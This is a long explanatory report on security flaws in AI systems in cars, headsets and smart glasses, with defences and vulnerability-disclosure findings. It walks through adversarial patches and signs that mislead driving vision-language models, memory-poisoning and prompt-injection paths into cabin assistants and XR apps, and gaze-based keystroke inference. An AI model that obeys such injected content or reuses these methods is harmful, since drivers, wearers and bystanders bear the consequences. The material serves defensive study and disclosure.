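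First, GPT-4o picks a part of the scene where somebody could plausibly attach a patch. The software then adjusts the patch's pattern and outline over 300 rounds, using three public image encoders. As in the earlier attacks on image descriptions, it moves the picture's vectors towards those of a target picture, here one with a stop sign, and relies on the patch also working against the model under attack. Unlike CHAI, the method therefore doesn't need that model's answers to refine the pattern.

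The researchers tested 992 street scenes. They asked each model what the vehicle should do next and counted the patch as successful only if the model chose its action because of the false stop sign. The patch succeeded in 37.4% of trials on GPT-4o, 25.4% on GPT-4.1, 18.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 17.5% on OpenAI's reasoning model o3. When they asked GPT-4o only which object mattered most for the next driving decision, the success rate was 40.3%. A defence called PAD, which looks for patches and removes them, cut that rate to 16.8%, while JPEG compression cut it only to 33.9%.

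Printing the patch weakened the attack, which fooled GPT-4o in five of ten real street scenes with the digital patch and in two with the printed one. Two successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate for the printed patch anywhere between about 6% and 51%. The researchers photographed the printed patches with a phone and did not test them on a vehicle.

CHAI's 81.8% and PhysPatch's 37.4% on GPT-4o are not a fair comparison of words with patterns, because CHAI had repeated access to the target model, involved a different task and was not limited to changes as faint as PhysPatch's. Burbano and colleagues also tested a patch of their own on the landing task, against the open model LLaVA-v1.6. It succeeded 10% of the time when it covered 5.5% of the picture, and 40% when it covered 64%. They concluded that patches are impractical against models that reason in language. PhysPatch's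 results with a much smaller patch weaken that conclusion, although they come from a different task.

Passers-by can read a sign, which is a drawback for the attacker. Burbano and colleagues found examples in which signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked. A faint pattern is harder for people to recognise as an attack.

Neither study attacked a model that its developers had trained specifically to drive. Burbano's team asked general-purpose models DriveLM's questions, and Guo's team excluded the DriveLM model because they considered it too closely fitted to its own data. Training a model to drive might make it ignore irrelevant text, but neither study tested this. The models tested date from 2024 and 2025, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current models.

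### How content reaches a cabin assistant and waits

An attacker can target a cabin assistant remotely. The assistant takes in messages, calendar entries and replies from online services, any of which can contain an indirect prompt injection.

Stappen and colleagues, who work at BMW and the Technical University of Munich, analysed how such an attack could unfold. They draw the system as a network of actors, such as the assistant and outside services, and data stores, such as its memory and the driver's messages. They distinguish the poison path, the route by which malicious content reaches its victim, from the trigger path, the series of actions that makes the victim take it in, because content can sit harmlessly in a data store until something causes the assistant to read it.

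Suppose a driver asks the assistant to reserve a table, and an attacker controls the restaurant's booking software. The assistant contacts that software through Agent2Agent (A2A), a Google protocol for communication between AI agents. The reply confirms the booking but also contains text that the assistant treats as a request to remember something. The assistant stores it in long-term memory, which completes the first part of the poison path but has no other effect that day.

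A week later, an ordinary question from the driver triggers the attack by making the assistant consult its memory. The stored text enters the model's input alongside the driver's real preferences, and the assistant may follow it, for instance by sending the car's location to a stranger. A2A can verify that the reply came from the booking software, but it leaves the receiving assistant to check the content. It also doesn't mark whether an instruction came from a person or another program. The flaw therefore lies in the integration, and encrypting the connection wouldn't fix it.

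The researchers built an open-source tool that searches a diagram of this kind for the easiest attacks. It gives each step a cost:

cost of passing on the content + cost of opening the channel + cost of getting the content read.

If each action counts as one step, the booking attack takes three steps: sending the malicious reply, storing it and getting the assistant to read it later. The attacker doesn't have to open the channel because the driver already did. If the driver had never contacted the restaurant, the attacker would first have to bring about that conversation, so the attack would take at least four steps.

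The network model and the tool are analytical, and the researchers didn't test them on a production car. The tool shows that a path exists but doesn't estimate how likely an attack along it is to succeed. It also treats every link as equally easy to exploit, even though some models resist injections better than others.

Stappen and colleagues cite EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, as a real example of the two-part pattern. The attacker sent an email, and the attack began when the user later asked an innocent question that made Copilot retrieve the email. According to Schneier on Security's *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Assistants* (2025), *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025) demonstrated 14 attack scenarios on Gemini-based assistants on the web and on phones, using emails, calendar invitations and shared documents. Mercedes-Benz's assistant also uses Gemini,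 but it has its own permissions and connections, so these results don't establish that the car is vulnerable.

Asking the driver to confirm each sensitive action would block some attacks, but a driver in traffic has little attention to spare. In another of the researchers' examples, a manipulated WhatsApp message persuades the driver to give the harmful command. Even a harmless-looking exchange can be dangerous. Stappen and colleagues cite evidence that voice interactions can impair a driver's attention for up to 27 seconds afterwards, during which a car at 72 km/h travels 540 metres.

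### From a false memory to a slower car

A cabin assistant that only opens windows has limited influence on driving, but the danger grows if carmakers let it pass the driver's wishes to the software that plans the journey. *Security Risks of Agentic Vehicles* (Eslami and Yu, 2025) examines a proposed design of this kind. A personal agent talks to the driver, remembers preferences and sends a summary of what the driver wants to a driving strategy agent, which proposes a speed, route or lane change. A safety check then applies fixed rules, such as those on collision distance and acceleration, before the proposal reaches the ordinary planning and control software.

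They tested the design with the language model Llama 3.1 by inserting one false claim into the personal agent's memory, that a minor fault made speeds above about 45 km/h inadvisable. When the driver later asked for an urgent trip, the personal agent combined this with the supposed fault and produced a request for a cautious journey. The strategy agent turned that request into a low target speed. The safety check found no breach of its physical limits and let the proposal through.

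Across eight scenarios, target speeds fell from 80–90 km/h to 30–60 km/h. In a second test, the attacker sent false roadworks information through the link to roadside equipment, without changing the memory. One target speed fell from about 90 to 36 km/h, and another, on a residential road, fell from 45 to 9 km/h.

A low speed may satisfy every rule in the safety check and still be dangerous. A car travelling at 36 km/h in 90 km/h traffic is 15 metres per second slower than the vehicles around it. A vehicle 50 metres behind would reach it in just over three seconds unless its driver braked or changed lanes.

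These are small demonstrations. Eslami and Yu placed the false information in the system themselves, so they didn't test how hard it would be for an attacker to do so. They compared target speeds and didn't drive a vehicle. They also rated 15 threats on four-point scales for safety impact, stealth, persistence and distortion of goals, using their own judgement rather than measured risks. Memory poisoning scores 4 out of 16 in a manually driven car with a simple assistant and 15 in an autonomous car with a highly capable one.

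### Checks that could stop a false instruction

Checking the format of commands would stop none of these attacks. *From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (2026) analyses a robot in which one module assembles whatever context it receives, another relays whatever the cloud language model returns, and a third carries out any plan with valid syntax. Each module works as designed, but none checks whether the instruction makes sense.

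Removing all text from camera images would block CHAI's signs, but Burbano and colleagues reject this because it would also stop a car from following a temporary sign or a road worker's board. They see little hope for authentication on public streets, where a car can't identify in advance who may legitimately direct it. They argue that the vehicle has to assess whether an instruction is appropriate to its situation.

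A fixed collision rule can cover part of that judgement. If CHAI's sign causes a command to drive towards a pedestrian, the safety check in Eslami and Yu's design should reject it. This works only if the check detects the pedestrian through a source that the sign can't influence, such as radar or a separate object detector. If it relies on the language model's own description of the scene, one error can make both the model and the check fail.

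The false memory requires different checks, because driving at 40 km/h doesn't break any physical limit. Eslami and Yu recommend recording which memories, sensor readings and outside tools influenced each proposal. Software could then reject a supposed driver preference that came from a booking service's text, and compare a claimed fault with the car's own diagnostic data. They also recommend checking messages about roadworks against maps, other sensors and earlier readings to detect false ones.

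Eslami and Yu also describe an optional monitor that would check whether a proposal fits the scene and the vehicle's usual behaviour. It could detect that an urgent trip had become unusually slow. If the monitor used a language model, an attacker might mislead it too, so they would give it little authority and never let it override the fixed rules. Comparing several sources also takes time, so their design falls back on those rules when the monitor doesn't respond. They haven't yet built or tested these defences.

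## AI in headsets and smart glasses

Headsets and smart glasses inform a person rather than control a machine, so an attack on their AI causes harm mostly by changing what the wearer sees, hears and then does. A false answer can send the wearer the wrong way or hide an allergy warning. Some sensors also point at the wearer, and their data can leak.

### From the sensors to the reply

*Evil Vizier*, Zhang and colleagues' review of headset systems, sorts 25 systems by the data they use. Seventeen use a microphone, 15 use a camera, eight use eye tracking and four use motion sensors. The microphone picks up the wearer's question, and the camera shows what is in front of them. Gaze data indicates which object they are paying attention to, and motion data shows what they have just been doing.

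The device processes this data and queries a model that often runs on a remote server. Developers commonly add standing instructions to the query, and the wearer never sees them.

Of the 24 systems that the review classifies by trigger, 17 call the model when the user asks something and 7 call it automatically. Automatic calls give an attacker more opportunities, but they happen in the background, which makes an attack hard to time. User-triggered calls are rarer, but an attacker can often recognize them by a gesture or wake word.

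Fifteen of the 25 systems reply with speech or visual overlays, and the other ten generate code or data that builds virtual objects. *PRISM-XR* (2026) notes that early headset agents of the second kind worked mainly from text and produced scripts or structured data to control objects. The simplest smart glasses described in *From Seeing to Acting* (2026), a survey, only record or relay information. They don't interpret the scene, so most of the attacks below don't apply to them.

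### Libraries that share one scene

A headset's operating system keeps applications separate by giving each its own memory, and a component called the compositor combines their images into one view. Xiu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) assume this separation holds in *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models under Contradictory Virtual Content Attacks in Augmented Reality*. Under this assumption, a malicious application can add misleading objects to the view, but it can't change another application's objects.

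This separation doesn't protect an application from a malicious library inside it, which is the main threat in *Evil Vizier*. Such a library shares the scene and, like any other code in the application, can read, change or react to anything the programmers have declared public. Private elements are available only to the part of the program that owns them.

A library with this much access could draw a false label itself, but going through the model gives the attacker two advantages. The application presents the false information as its own answer, and the model can adapt that information to a scene the attacker has never seen.

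### Replacing an answer on the Quest 3

Zhang and colleagues first attacked QuestCameraKit, a package for building Quest 3 applications that use the headset's camera images. The wearer makes a hand gesture and asks a question aloud. The software waits about a second so that the hand doesn't block the view, then takes a picture. It sends the picture and the transcribed question to GPT-4o and reads out the answer.

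The gesture triggers a public event, so a malicious library can detect that a question is coming. The researchers' library waited 1.1 seconds and then sent the model its own query. Because the application plays a later reply over an earlier one, the wearer heard the answer to the attacker's query, even though the library never changed the real question or its answer. Variations in the model's response time could make the attack fail, because the attacker's reply must arrive after the real one.

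In one example, the wearer asked for a description of the scene and heard an unrelated story. In another, they asked where the door was and heard the opposite direction. GPT-4o refused a request to suggest a dangerous movement, but the wearer then heard the refusal instead of a real answer about the scene.

### Misleading Ray-Ban Meta glasses with real objects

In the second demonstration, the researchers changed the physical scene in front of the camera on Meta's Ray-Ban glasses and asked the built-in assistant about it. The assistant treated the scene as trustworthy, and the attack needed no malicious library.

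A sticker on a packet of biscuits made the assistant name a different brand and report about 200 calories instead of 170. Text on a computer screen made it say hello or announce a sale at the cosmetics chain Sephora instead of describing the screen. Both attacks are indirect prompt injections through an image, like those described earlier for other multimodal models. The wearer gets bad dietary advice or an advertisement presented as an answer.

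Two other failures in the same demonstration were natural model errors rather than attacks, because nobody had planted false information. The assistant explained how to wash a sink full of dishes but did not notice a mobile phone among them. It also recommended a heating time for a bowl in a microwave, although the bowl contained a metal spoon and no food.

QuestCameraKit, using GPT-4o, also missed the phone but did warn about metal in the microwave. The researchers suggest that Meta's assistant did worse because it used a weaker Llama model, but one differing answer is little evidence for that.

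### Altering product data in XR-Objects

XR-Objects is a Google prototype for Android that attaches menus to real objects. One model finds an object, such as a drink, and draws a box around it. The software crops a screenshot to that box and sends it to another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which returns the product's name, price, calories and other details. The menu then appears beside the object. All this happens without the user asking for it.

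The system is vulnerable because the screenshot includes virtual objects. Zhang and colleagues wrote a library that drew nearly transparent text over the scene, faint to a person but legible to the model. If the text fell inside the box, it became part of the query. The menu then displayed a price of 9,999 dollars, a false name or an invented calorie count. In other examples, it hid allergy information, described an expired product as safe or showed no details at all. A company could use this to steer buyers away from a rival's product.

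Text can be hidden from the wearer without being faint if it is in a part of the screenshot they can't see. *Through Human Eyes and Machine Eyes* (Xiu, 2026) compares what a Quest 3 captures with what its wearer sees. The screenshot is a rectangle of 3,840 by 2,160 pixels from the left eye's viewpoint, while the visible area is roughly an ellipse. If that ellipse touched all four sides of the rectangle, it would cover π/4 of it, leaving about 21% in the corners. A software library could keep virtual text in one of those corners however the wearer turned, but a printed sign would come into view when they looked towards it.

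Xiu was the only observer and marked the visible boundary by eye on a whiteboard grid, so the measurement is approximate and applies to one face and one headset. The method suits applications that send the whole screenshot, and wouldn't work well against XR-Objects, which crops the picture to the object before sending it. The same gap can leak private information without an attacker, for instance if a document lies outside the wearer's view but inside the picture sent to a server.

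### Corrupting generated code in LLMR

LLMR is a Microsoft system that lets a HoloLens 2 user create virtual objects by describing them. It uses five language-model components. One plans the task, one selects the skills it requires, one describes the existing scene, one writes the Unity code, and one checks the compiler's messages and helps correct errors.

The component that writes the code takes its instructions from a public text field. A malicious library can add text to that field after the user makes an ordinary request, such as for a sphere. In Zhang and colleagues' examples, the system made a cube instead, covered the sphere with a larger object or deleted everything else in the scene. It also created a large invisible object in front of the user, which blocked them from interacting with anything behind it, and wrote code that simulated input from the user.

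Other additions made the code print the user's position, motion-sensor readings or data about the headset's performance. Printing this data doesn't send it to anyone, but the researchers suggest that an attacker could attach it to an object in a session shared with other people. All the attacks got past LLMR's checking component. That component works from compiler messages, so harmful code that compiles correctly may give it nothing to repair.

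The researchers then tested GPT-5 as a defence, using 14 malicious instructions and the code generated from them. It flagged four cases when checking the code and four when checking the instructions. Two cases were flagged by both checks, so together they caught six of the 14 and missed eight. With so few cases, the result is compatible with a true detection rate of about 21% to 67%.

That is a weak result, given that GPT-5's prompt listed the kinds of attack to look for. It did worst on data leaks and on instructions that altered an object's appearance or behaviour. The researchers suspect that its training included too little headset code. But the problem may be more basic, because a request for the user's position is legitimate in a navigation program but suspicious in one that draws spheres, and neither the instruction nor the code shows who asked for it. A record of where each part of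 an instruction came from, as Eslami and Yu proposed for cars, would supply that information. The test also gives no result for harmless code, so it doesn't show how many false alarms GPT-5 would raise.

### Why these examples give no success rates

The four demonstrations prove that the attack routes exist but don't show how often an attack would work, because Zhang and colleagues present selected examples instead of a fixed set of trials with every failure counted. They looked for wordings that GPT-4o wouldn't refuse and didn't report how many they discarded. An attack that works 5% of the time has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts.

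Some of the findings depend less on the model than others. Replacing GPT-4o with a newer model wouldn't make the gesture event private or stop one reply from playing over another. But the sticker and the faint text work only if the model follows them, and the models tested in 2025 have since had successors. XR-Objects and LLMR are research systems, so the results are limited evidence of how common these flaws are in the applications people buy.

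### Printed instructions photographed through glasses

*Devil in the Lens* (Li, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) reports success rates from a test using Meta's smart glasses. The researchers put printed instructions in indoor scenes, took more than 200 photographs with the glasses, and gave the photographs to 12 vision-language models. The images have the quality of a real product's camera, but the results don't apply directly to Meta's own assistant, which wasn't among the models.

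The attacker in this study can place text in the surroundings but doesn't know exactly what the wearer will ask. Near a staircase, for example, the wearer is likely to ask whether the way ahead is safe. GPT-5.2 proposed instructions of at most 15 words for each type of scene, and the researchers tested them on digital images before printing the best ones. GPT-5.2 also judged the answers. It counted a wrong direction as a successful attack only if the model didn't say that the direction came from the printed text, because saying so could warn the wearer.

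The table shows results for seven of the models, using photographs taken in bright light from no more than 2 metres away. The last column gives results for a defence that blurs suspicious text.

| Model | Refuses to describe the scene | Wrong exit direction | Hazard on stairs missed | Hazard missed, text blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 31% | 77% | 100% | 12% |
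| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0% | 4% | 19% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 23% | 88% | 8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4% | 54% | 0% | Not given |
| GPT-4o | 35% | 0% | 62% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 31% | 0% | 62% | 23% |

No model was consistently resistant. Gemini 3 Flash never missed the hazard but gave the wrong exit direction more than half the time, while GPT-4o showed the opposite pattern. Most of the published rates are multiples of 1/26, which suggests that each was measured on 26 photographs. If so, GPT-4o's 62% is compatible with a true rate of about 43% to 78%. The abstract gives 60% as the highest rate in real settings, well below the 100% for individual tasks, probably because the 60% figure is an average over several tasks.

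Distance affected the attack's success more than lighting or viewing angle did. Averaged over the tasks, the success rate against Qwen3-VL-235B fell from 67% at 1 metre to 29% at 2.5 metres, and against GPT-4o from 26% to zero. This offers limited protection to somebody walking towards a sign, because at 1.4 metres per second they cover those 1.5 metres in about a second.

A sighted wearer may notice a printed instruction and disregard the answer, but a blind wearer who relies on the glasses to find stairs can't. The researchers also used Chinese and German text, which a wearer might not understand, and fluorescent ink that appears only under ultraviolet light. Their scenes were fairly controlled, and several of the models, including GPT-4o, were already old when the study appeared. The rates are therefore better evidence that many models share the weakness than of how the newest ones behave.

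### Defences for a shared view

Blurring suspicious text was effective in that test. The software detects text in the image, and a separate language model scores each piece from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be a malicious instruction. The software blurs anything that scores above 0.7 and leaves the rest unchanged, so a wearer can still ask about an ordinary menu or street sign. But an attacker who knew the method could look for wording that scored below the threshold, and Li and colleagues don't describe testing this. They acknowledge that aggressive filtering may remove useful text.

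Filtering text doesn't help when the misleading object is an arrow or a symbol. Xiu and colleagues therefore tested whether vision-language models can detect virtual objects that contradict each other, such as an arrow pointing left beside a sign indicating right. They recorded 312 short videos on a Quest 3, half with a contradiction and half without, and ten people checked the labels. The 11 models tested understood the scenes reasonably well but had considerable room for improvement, and the researchers found it hard to make them both accurate and fast.

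Even a perfect detector of contradictions would miss much of what the attack on XR-Objects does, because one false price on the menu contradicts nothing if no other virtual object mentions a price. False alarms could also be a problem when contradictory scenes are rare. If a detector caught 90% of contradictory scenes and wrongly flagged 10% of ordinary ones, 90% of its alarms would be correct on a set divided equally between the two. If only one scene in 1,000 were contradictory, fewer than 1% of its alarms would be correct.

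Changing the application's design avoids some of these problems. Zhang and colleagues recommend private events, which would have made it harder for the Quest 3 library to detect when a question was coming. They also recommend limiting access to pictures that contain virtual objects, or marking the virtual parts before a model receives them. An application like XR-Objects could send the plain camera image, since the drink it asks about is real. This would keep virtual text from the model, but not a sticker on the drink. Applications that need to describe virtual objects could send a list of them with their sources instead of relying on pixels alone.

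Their other recommendations have less support. They advise developers to keep standing instructions secret because QuestCameraKit, whose instructions were private, was harder to attack than XR-Objects, whose instructions were public. But the two systems also used different models, so secrecy may not explain the difference.

They also recommend the most powerful model available. In the 2026 test, however, larger models were generally easier to mislead. The 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL missed the hazard on the stairs in every photograph, while the 7-billion version missed it in 19%. This may be partly because larger models read better, as Burbano and colleagues suggested for driving models. A stronger model may still be better at noticing ordinary hazards, such as a spoon in a microwave, so developers have to test for both kinds of failure.

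### How an avatar's eyes revealed typing

A headset can also reveal information about its wearer through what it generates for other people. On the Apple Vision Pro, the wearer types by looking at a key on a virtual keyboard and confirming with a finger gesture. Apple doesn't give applications the gaze data, and only the operating system controls the keyboard. But in video calls the headset shows other participants a Persona, a generated likeness that copies the wearer's expressions and eye movements.

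In *GAZEploit*, Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) used a four-step method to infer what people typed from a recording of the Persona alone. The attacker could be another participant in a call or someone watching a live stream.

1. A neural network estimates the direction of the avatar's gaze in each frame, and other software measures how far its eyes are open.
2. A second network finds the periods of typing. During typing, the gaze stays within a small area, pauses at regular intervals and is interrupted by fewer blinks. In one recording, the user blinked once in 40 seconds while typing and about once every seven seconds otherwise.
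3. The software treats each pause between two rapid eye movements as a key press. It found 12,428 of 12,839 real key presses and reported another 2,039 that hadn't happened.
4. It works out where the keyboard is and which key each pause corresponds to.

The last step uses simple geometry. If the wearer looks straight at the centre of the keyboard and then turns their eyes sideways by an angle a, their gaze moves across it by

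distance to the keyboard × tan(a).

At 1 metre, an angle of 3 degrees corresponds to about 5 centimetres. The attacker doesn't know the distance, but a different distance only enlarges or shrinks the whole pattern. Keys near the edges, such as the space bar and return, show the keyboard's size and where it ends. The software then calculates a probability for each key close to the estimated point.

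The researchers collected data from 30 people. The table shows how often the correct character was the software's first guess or among its first five.

| Text typed | First guess | First five guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | 38.7% | 92.1% |
| Passwords | 34.6% | 77.0% |
| Web and email addresses | 35.3% | 86.1% |
| Numeric passcodes | 59.1% | 73.0% |

These rates are for single characters, so they overstate how often an attacker would recover a whole password. If errors were independent, the first five guesses for each character would include the correct one for all eight characters of a password only 0.77⁸, or 12%, of the time. The reduced search of 5⁸ = 390,625 combinations that Wang and colleagues give for an eight-character password would succeed only in those cases.

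The reported success rates for complete six-digit passcodes are 8.3% on the first attempt, 16.6% within four attempts and 25.0% within 32. A locked device may realistically allow four attempts, but probably not 32. Messages are easier to recover because a dictionary can rule out impossible words.

The avatar software worked as designed and copied the eyes accurately. The flaw was in the integration. The operating system protected the gaze data but let the avatar show the same eye movements to other people. The attack required eye tracking, typing by gaze and a shared avatar that showed the user's eye movements, and at the time only the Vision Pro combined all three.

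According to MacTrast, a technology news site, the researchers told Apple about the flaw in April 2024. On 29 July, Apple (2024) released visionOS 1.3, which suspends the Persona while the virtual keyboard is active. It added the flaw to its security notes on 5 September. INCIBE's *CVE-2024-40865* (2024), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates its severity at 5.3 out of 10. The researchers had also suggested shuffling the keys, which would keep glances from revealing what was typed but slow down typing. They also suggested a clearer signal that the Persona was being shared. The existing green dot was small, and another window could cover it.

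Suspending the avatar during typing removes the wearer's eye movements from the call, so an attacker can't recover them with a better gaze-estimation model. But *Apple Vision Pro* (2026), a review of the headset, notes that the Persona still shows eye movements the rest of the time. It also describes iTrace, a research tool that maps a wearer's attention using only the gaze positions recorded when the wearer pinches or clicks. Suspending the avatar also relies on the operating system detecting that its own keyboard is active, so it might not protect a keypad that an application draws itself.

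## How vulnerabilities are found and reported

Researchers tested the Vision Pro, found that its avatars revealed what users typed, and told Apple. People also find flaws by reading source code, testing cars on the road or hacking products for prize money, and each method tends to uncover different flaws.

### What each method reveals

In a manual code audit, a person reads the source code and looks for unsafe operations. This works best for software flaws, because an unsafe function call looks similar wherever it occurs. After Oligo's researchers found such a call in Meta's inference server, they could look for it in other inference servers. An auditor can also find integration flaws by following data from one component to the next. But a code audit will not reveal that a model misclassifies a sign with stickers on it.

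Researchers find model flaws mainly through laboratory and road experiments. They present a chosen input, such as a printed pattern or a laser pulse, and measure how the model or the whole car responds. Tests on complete products can reveal protections that a laboratory test misses, such as the sign memory in three of the four production cars described earlier. These product tests are expensive, which limits how often researchers can repeat them.

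In red-teaming, a group plays the attacker and tries to achieve a goal against a system, such as making an assistant disclose private data. If the target is a complete product, the group can find integration flaws as well as model flaws such as jailbreaks. Red-teamers often stop once an attack works, so their results may show that the attack is possible but not how often it would succeed.

A hacking competition offers prizes for breaking into chosen products before a deadline, while a bug bounty is a standing offer to pay for reports of flaws. Dennemeyer's *Cybersecurity in Mobility* (2026) reports that participants demonstrated 37 previously unknown flaws at Pwn2Own Automotive 2026 in Japan. One team took full control of a Tesla's infotainment software through a USB port by combining a flaw that leaked information with another that let them write data, much like the two-part attack on vLLM.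 Participants look for the flaws that the rules reward, so competitions and bounties reveal few model flaws unless somebody offers to pay for them.

### A competition with 48 cars

*Towards Understanding and Characterizing Vulnerabilities in Intelligent Connected Vehicles through Real-World Exploits* (Wang, Ning and colleagues, 2026) analyses 649 flaws exploited on real vehicles. Most came from eight competitions that the researchers organised in China between January 2023 and April 2024. Each competition lasted about 15 days and involved six vehicle models, for a total of 48 models from 19 manufacturers, including BMW, Tesla and Audi.

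Each team received a car and its phone app but no technical documentation. After finding a flaw, the team had to repeat the attack on a second car of the same model without legitimate access to it. This rule excluded attacks that work only for the car's owner.

The teams submitted 751 reports, and other researchers sent in 139 outside the competitions. The organisers tested the reports on real vehicles and removed duplicates, which left 592 vulnerabilities from the competitions and 57 from the other reports. They paid more than $340,000 in bounties, an average of just over $500 per confirmed vulnerability.

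| Location | Vulnerabilities | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud platform | 245 | 37.8% |
| Infotainment system | 208 | 32.0% |
| Phone app | 66 | 10.2% |
| Driver assistance, gateways and other control units | 46 | 7.1% |
| Network | 31 | 4.8% |
| Telematics unit, which links the car to the outside | 28 | 4.3% |
| Radio components, such as contactless keys | 15 | 2.3% |
| Charging points | 10 | 1.5% |

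Many of the flaws were basic. Faulty authorisation accounted for 236, including 75 weak passwords, and another 112 leaked information. Only 20 were memory errors such as integer overflows. Some cars still had flaws for which patches had been available since 2017.

The person who submitted a flaw and the organisers' experts rated its severity by agreeing on scores from 1 to 4 for how easy the attack was and how much harm it could do. They rated 55% of the flaws low, 34% medium and 9% high. Nine flaws (1.4%) were critical, mainly because they affected every car of a brand or model, or more than 300,000 vehicles.

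The competitions also show that the methods overlap. Participants found 243 of the 245 cloud flaws by penetration testing, which means probing a running system from outside. They found 146 of the 208 infotainment flaws by code audit, but they weren't given the source code, so they first had to reconstruct readable code from the car's software, a process called reverse engineering.

### How many flaws concerned driver assistance or AI

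At most 46 of the 649 flaws were in driver-assistance units. The researchers counted these units only as part of a group that also includes gateways, which pass messages between a car's internal networks, and simple units such as receivers for Bluetooth keys.

They classed ten flaws as able to cause a driving accident, all of them in this group. Five involved false GPS signals, and five let an attacker install arbitrary software. None received a rating above medium. They classed 38% of all the flaws as able to give an attacker control of vehicle functions, so flaws outside driver-assistance units can also affect driving.

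The researchers did not count flaws in AI components, and none of the types they assigned the 649 flaws to corresponds to an adversarial example or a prompt injection. They also found no vulnerabilities in sensors. But they considered only software and excluded some categories related to autonomous driving, so the absence of model flaws isn't evidence that the models in these cars are secure.

Cars with Level 2 automation, which can steer and control their speed while the driver supervises, averaged 11.6 vulnerabilities. The average was 4.3 at Level 1, which automates less, and 5.3 at Level 3, which automates more. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference largely to complex infotainment systems, and the study included only six cars at each of the other two levels, so the averages don't show that driver assistance made the Level 2 cars less secure.

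### The Swedish study of reported flaws

Srijita Basu and colleagues at the University of Gothenburg and Chalmers University of Technology studied published vulnerability records rather than hacking cars. They collected 413 automotive vulnerabilities from the US National Vulnerability Database, covering January 2022 to September 2024, and checked them against other sources (Öz, 2026, *Your Car's Biggest Security Weakness Could Be Somewhere Unexpected*). External applications, such as phone apps, websites and cloud services, accounted for 36.2% of the vulnerabilities, chip systems and embedded software for 23.5%, and telematics for 14.8%.

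The external share has nearly tripled compared with earlier research on flaws from 2010 to 2019, according to Market Business News' *Connected-car security risks increasingly sit in apps and cloud services*. Basu's team also applied the earlier study's method to the newer records and still found an increase, so a change of method doesn't explain all of the rise.

Cloud platforms and phone apps together accounted for 48% of the flaws found in the competitions. Both studies found many flaws outside the car, but neither measured how common such flaws are among all that exist.

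Competition teams had a car, an app and about two weeks, so they were more likely to find weak passwords than faults that take months to uncover. Most participants also had experience in security competitions, so their skills suited this kind of target. The Swedish team could count only published flaws. A company can repair its own cloud service without publishing anything, but a chip maker has to tell its customers which products need an update. This may help explain why chips and embedded software make up almost a quarter of the Swedish sample.

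The choice of sources also affects how severe the flaws appear. About 45% of the flaws in the Swedish study had a high severity rating, compared with 9% in the competitions. The two studies used different scales, and people may not bother to publish minor flaws that would still earn a bounty, so published flaws aren't necessarily five times as likely to be serious.

The totals don't measure a driver's risk either. Öz reports that only 17 automotive-relevant vulnerabilities from the Swedish study's period appeared in the US government's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited.

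AI flaws are still hard to identify in these numbers. Chip.pl's *Najsłabszy punkt nowoczesnego auta. Nie znajduje się w samochodzie* (2026), a Polish article on the Swedish study, describes AI cabin assistants as a rapidly growing weak point because attackers can manipulate them into revealing passengers' data, but it gives no count of flaws to support this.

### What AI vendors accept

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, examined the policies of 264 companies in lists of AI products compiled by Gartner, a market research firm. They found that 36% had no public channel for reporting vulnerabilities and 18% explicitly mentioned AI risks. Among companies that provide models, 8% had no channel and 48% mentioned AI vulnerabilities.

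The table shows how often the policies accept or exclude some common types of flaw.

| Type of flaw | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Faulty authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model through its answers) | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| Adversarial examples | 4 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
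| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucinations | 1 | 6 |

Vendors readily accept reports of flaws that expose data or bypass permissions, whether or not a model is involved, but are much less willing to accept reports that a model gave a bad answer. Eight vendors excluded flaws without a demonstrated security impact, and seven excluded behaviour they considered normal for a model. Five rejected results that researchers couldn't reproduce consistently, four considered the risk low, and two said a patch wasn't possible. Google, for example, excludes jailbreaks partly because they affect only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely.

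That reasoning is strongest for a user who deliberately jailbreaks a chatbot, and weaker when a sign causes errors in someone else's car or glasses, because the person harmed didn't choose the input. Yet adversarial examples are mentioned only five times across all the policies, so anyone who finds such an attack will rarely know in advance whether the vendor will accept a report of it.

A company whose policy doesn't mention AI may still fix AI flaws. Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool, has such a policy but has repaired a prompt injection that let attackers run code. Among companies that also make headsets or headset software, Meta, Google and Microsoft give detailed guidance on AI flaws, Apple covers them in its general policy, and Samsung doesn't mention them. The sample comes from lists of AI products, so it is weak evidence about carmakers.

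Of 33 bounty programmes that published rewards for AI flaws, 20 paid the same as for other flaws, nine paid more than for most comparable flaws, and four paid less.

A researcher may also not know which company to tell about a vulnerability. If a cabin assistant runs on another company's model, the carmaker can restrict what the assistant does, but only the model's provider can retrain the model. Piao and colleagues recommend that application vendors either forward vulnerability reports to the provider or disclose which AI services they use.

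### Repairing a model flaw

Suppose a researcher finds a sticker that hides stop signs from a driver-assistance camera on 20% of approaches. The manufacturer first has to reproduce the result. With a software flaw such as vLLM's decoder error, the same malformed file normally triggers the same faulty operation every time. With the sticker, if approaches are independent, there is a 51% chance (0.8³) of seeing no failures in three approaches, and it takes 14 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A vendor that rejects anything it can't reproduce consistently may therefore reject a real flaw. A useful report must state the number of attempts, the success rate, the test conditions and the model version.

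Next, the manufacturer must find out which versions are affected. vLLM's developers could identify the releases that contained the faulty code. The car's manufacturer has to test the sticker on every version of the AI model still in use, and perhaps with every type of camera. A newer model may be more or less vulnerable, as the attacks on successive commercial models showed.

This step can be difficult for software too, particularly when competing carmakers use the same chips. In *An AUTOSAR-Aligned Architectural Study of Vulnerabilities in Automotive SoC Software*, Basu, Haraldsson and colleagues call for better ways to locate flaws in vehicle chip software.

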